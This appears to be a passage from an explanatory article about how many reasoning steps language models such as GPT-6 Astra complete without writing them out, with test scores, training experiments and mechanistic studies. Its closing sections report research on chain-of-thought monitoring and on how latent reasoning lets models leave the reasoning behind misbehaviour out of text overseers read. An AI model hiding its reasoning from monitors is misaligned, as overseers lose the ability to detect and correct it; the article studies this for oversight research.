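The newest scores come from an informal test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on each model. Subramani instructed the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

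Four of the questions form a series. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a capital city's airport bears, and the questions differ in how they identify the capital:

| Description of the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
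| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a lookup to the one above. Adding the step from Ulm to the Danube lowered Astra's accuracy only from 70% to 62%, a gap that could be chance with 50 runs each. Adding the step from Einstein to Ulm lowered it far more, although his birthplace is the better-known fact, so the number of hops alone does not determine how hard a question is. The 20% is also weak evidence that Astra completed the whole chain, because most surnames have between four and nine letters and a guess would often name the right element.

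In another pair of questions, extra steps made almost no difference. One asked for a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used in sake. The other asked the same thing but described sake as the national drink of a country and identified the country by its flag. Astra was always right on both, while Sol scored 0% and 5%. Flag, country, drink and grain are so closely associated that a model may not need to look them up one by one, and Subramani acknowledges that Astra may skip steps in some questions.

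Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two or three. These are one person's rough impressions from a small set of questions. But Subramani made up many of the questions for this test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

The improvement is hard to explain by depth alone, because OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computational depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that Astra loops its layers, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts stored in the early layers. Raschka, who examined the press claims that Astra is a looped transformer, cautions that the journalist may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one. He adds that a larger model with ordinary layers could also do more of its work before writing anything.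 We can't tell from Astra's scores which explanation is right, since OpenAI may have changed the model's size, data and architecture at the same time.

### A simpler task that smaller models fail

Given these results, some smaller models do surprisingly badly on a task that requires no stored facts. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu stated three people's birth years in the prompt, then added three sentences such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Picking one of the three years at random gives 33.3% accuracy.

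Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. None reliably beat guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

A lack of layers cannot be the reason, because these transformers have 32 layers and Sanford and colleagues' construction needs only three for two-hop induction, a similar task. Allen-Zhu stresses that a model may fail to learn a computation that its architecture can express.

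Scale is one possible cause. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn the two-hop task, but a model just large enough for it would still fail with three hops. Yet Gemma 3 4B, which has half as many parameters, correctly answered 25 of 46 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Those questions use facts that pretraining text repeats many times, and a direct association can help the model answer some of them. The link between Bob and Ann exists only in the prompt, so the model has to work out the answer from text that was not in its training data.

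The training data may matter as much as size. Allen-Zhu tested the models straight after pretraining, before the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that commercial models go through. He recommends adding simple reasoning examples to the training text well before the first trillion tokens, so that a model learns to prepare intermediate results while it is still acquiring knowledge. He did not test this in the largest models, for which a single run costs about $100,000.

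Scores can also change with the choice of questions. When the number test used only facts that seemed better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two hops, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. This nearly closed the gap between the models, although both question sets contained the same kind of two-hop question. The prompt also affects scores. Gemini saw 20 worked examples before each question, and Opus 4.5 handled chains in the prompt perfectly only when the prompt repeated them. A model that fails on a single short prompt may therefore have learned more than the failure suggests.

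### From scores to mechanisms

None of these tests shows how a model reaches its answer. Filtering out pairs that appear together makes memorized answers less likely, but a model may still map the input directly to the answer, as Khandelwal and Pavlick found for some tasks. Scores also can't show whether a model retrieves the two facts it needs for a sum in parallel.

SOCRATES comes closest to linking the two kinds of evidence. Yang and colleagues found that models more often formed an internal representation of the bridge on the types of question they answered well. This correlation is consistent with a chain of lookups but doesn't prove one. Establishing whether Gemini or Astra chains lookups would require interventions on their hidden states, like the swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

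### Reasoning that overseers cannot read

How much reasoning a model can do without writing it out matters for oversight, whatever the mechanism. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that people can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. They call the method promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. As models complete more steps within a forward pass, they can leave more of the reasoning behind an action out of the text.

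The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than they anticipated. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

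A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may not require a long chain of lookups. The model may do much of the work in parallel, or recognize a pattern that the student has to discover. Subramani notes that Astra fails some multi-hop questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. Without writing out its steps, Astra is therefore weaker at following long chains of stored facts than at some other kinds of reasoning.

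OpenAI reports the same trend in GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack, the model's documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in how well its written reasoning can be monitored compared with earlier models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied how pretraining, architecture and later training affect monitorability. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), finds that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also help. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but they expect written reasoning to become less informative as models improve.

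If they are right, better pretraining already helps models reason more without text, so developers may not need to do anything special. Subramani objects that greater intelligence doesn't explain this by itself, since some specific mechanism must allow the additional retrievals. Experiments on smaller models suggest several candidates, including extra copies of facts in later layers and bridge states that those layers can use. Either could accompany lower perplexity, but the published results do not show which one changed.

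Tests of stored facts may also underestimate how much a model can work out during a real task without writing out its reasoning. An agent that has read files and messages has many of the relevant facts in its prompt, and Opus 4.5 could follow chains of facts given in the prompt that it could not complete from memory.
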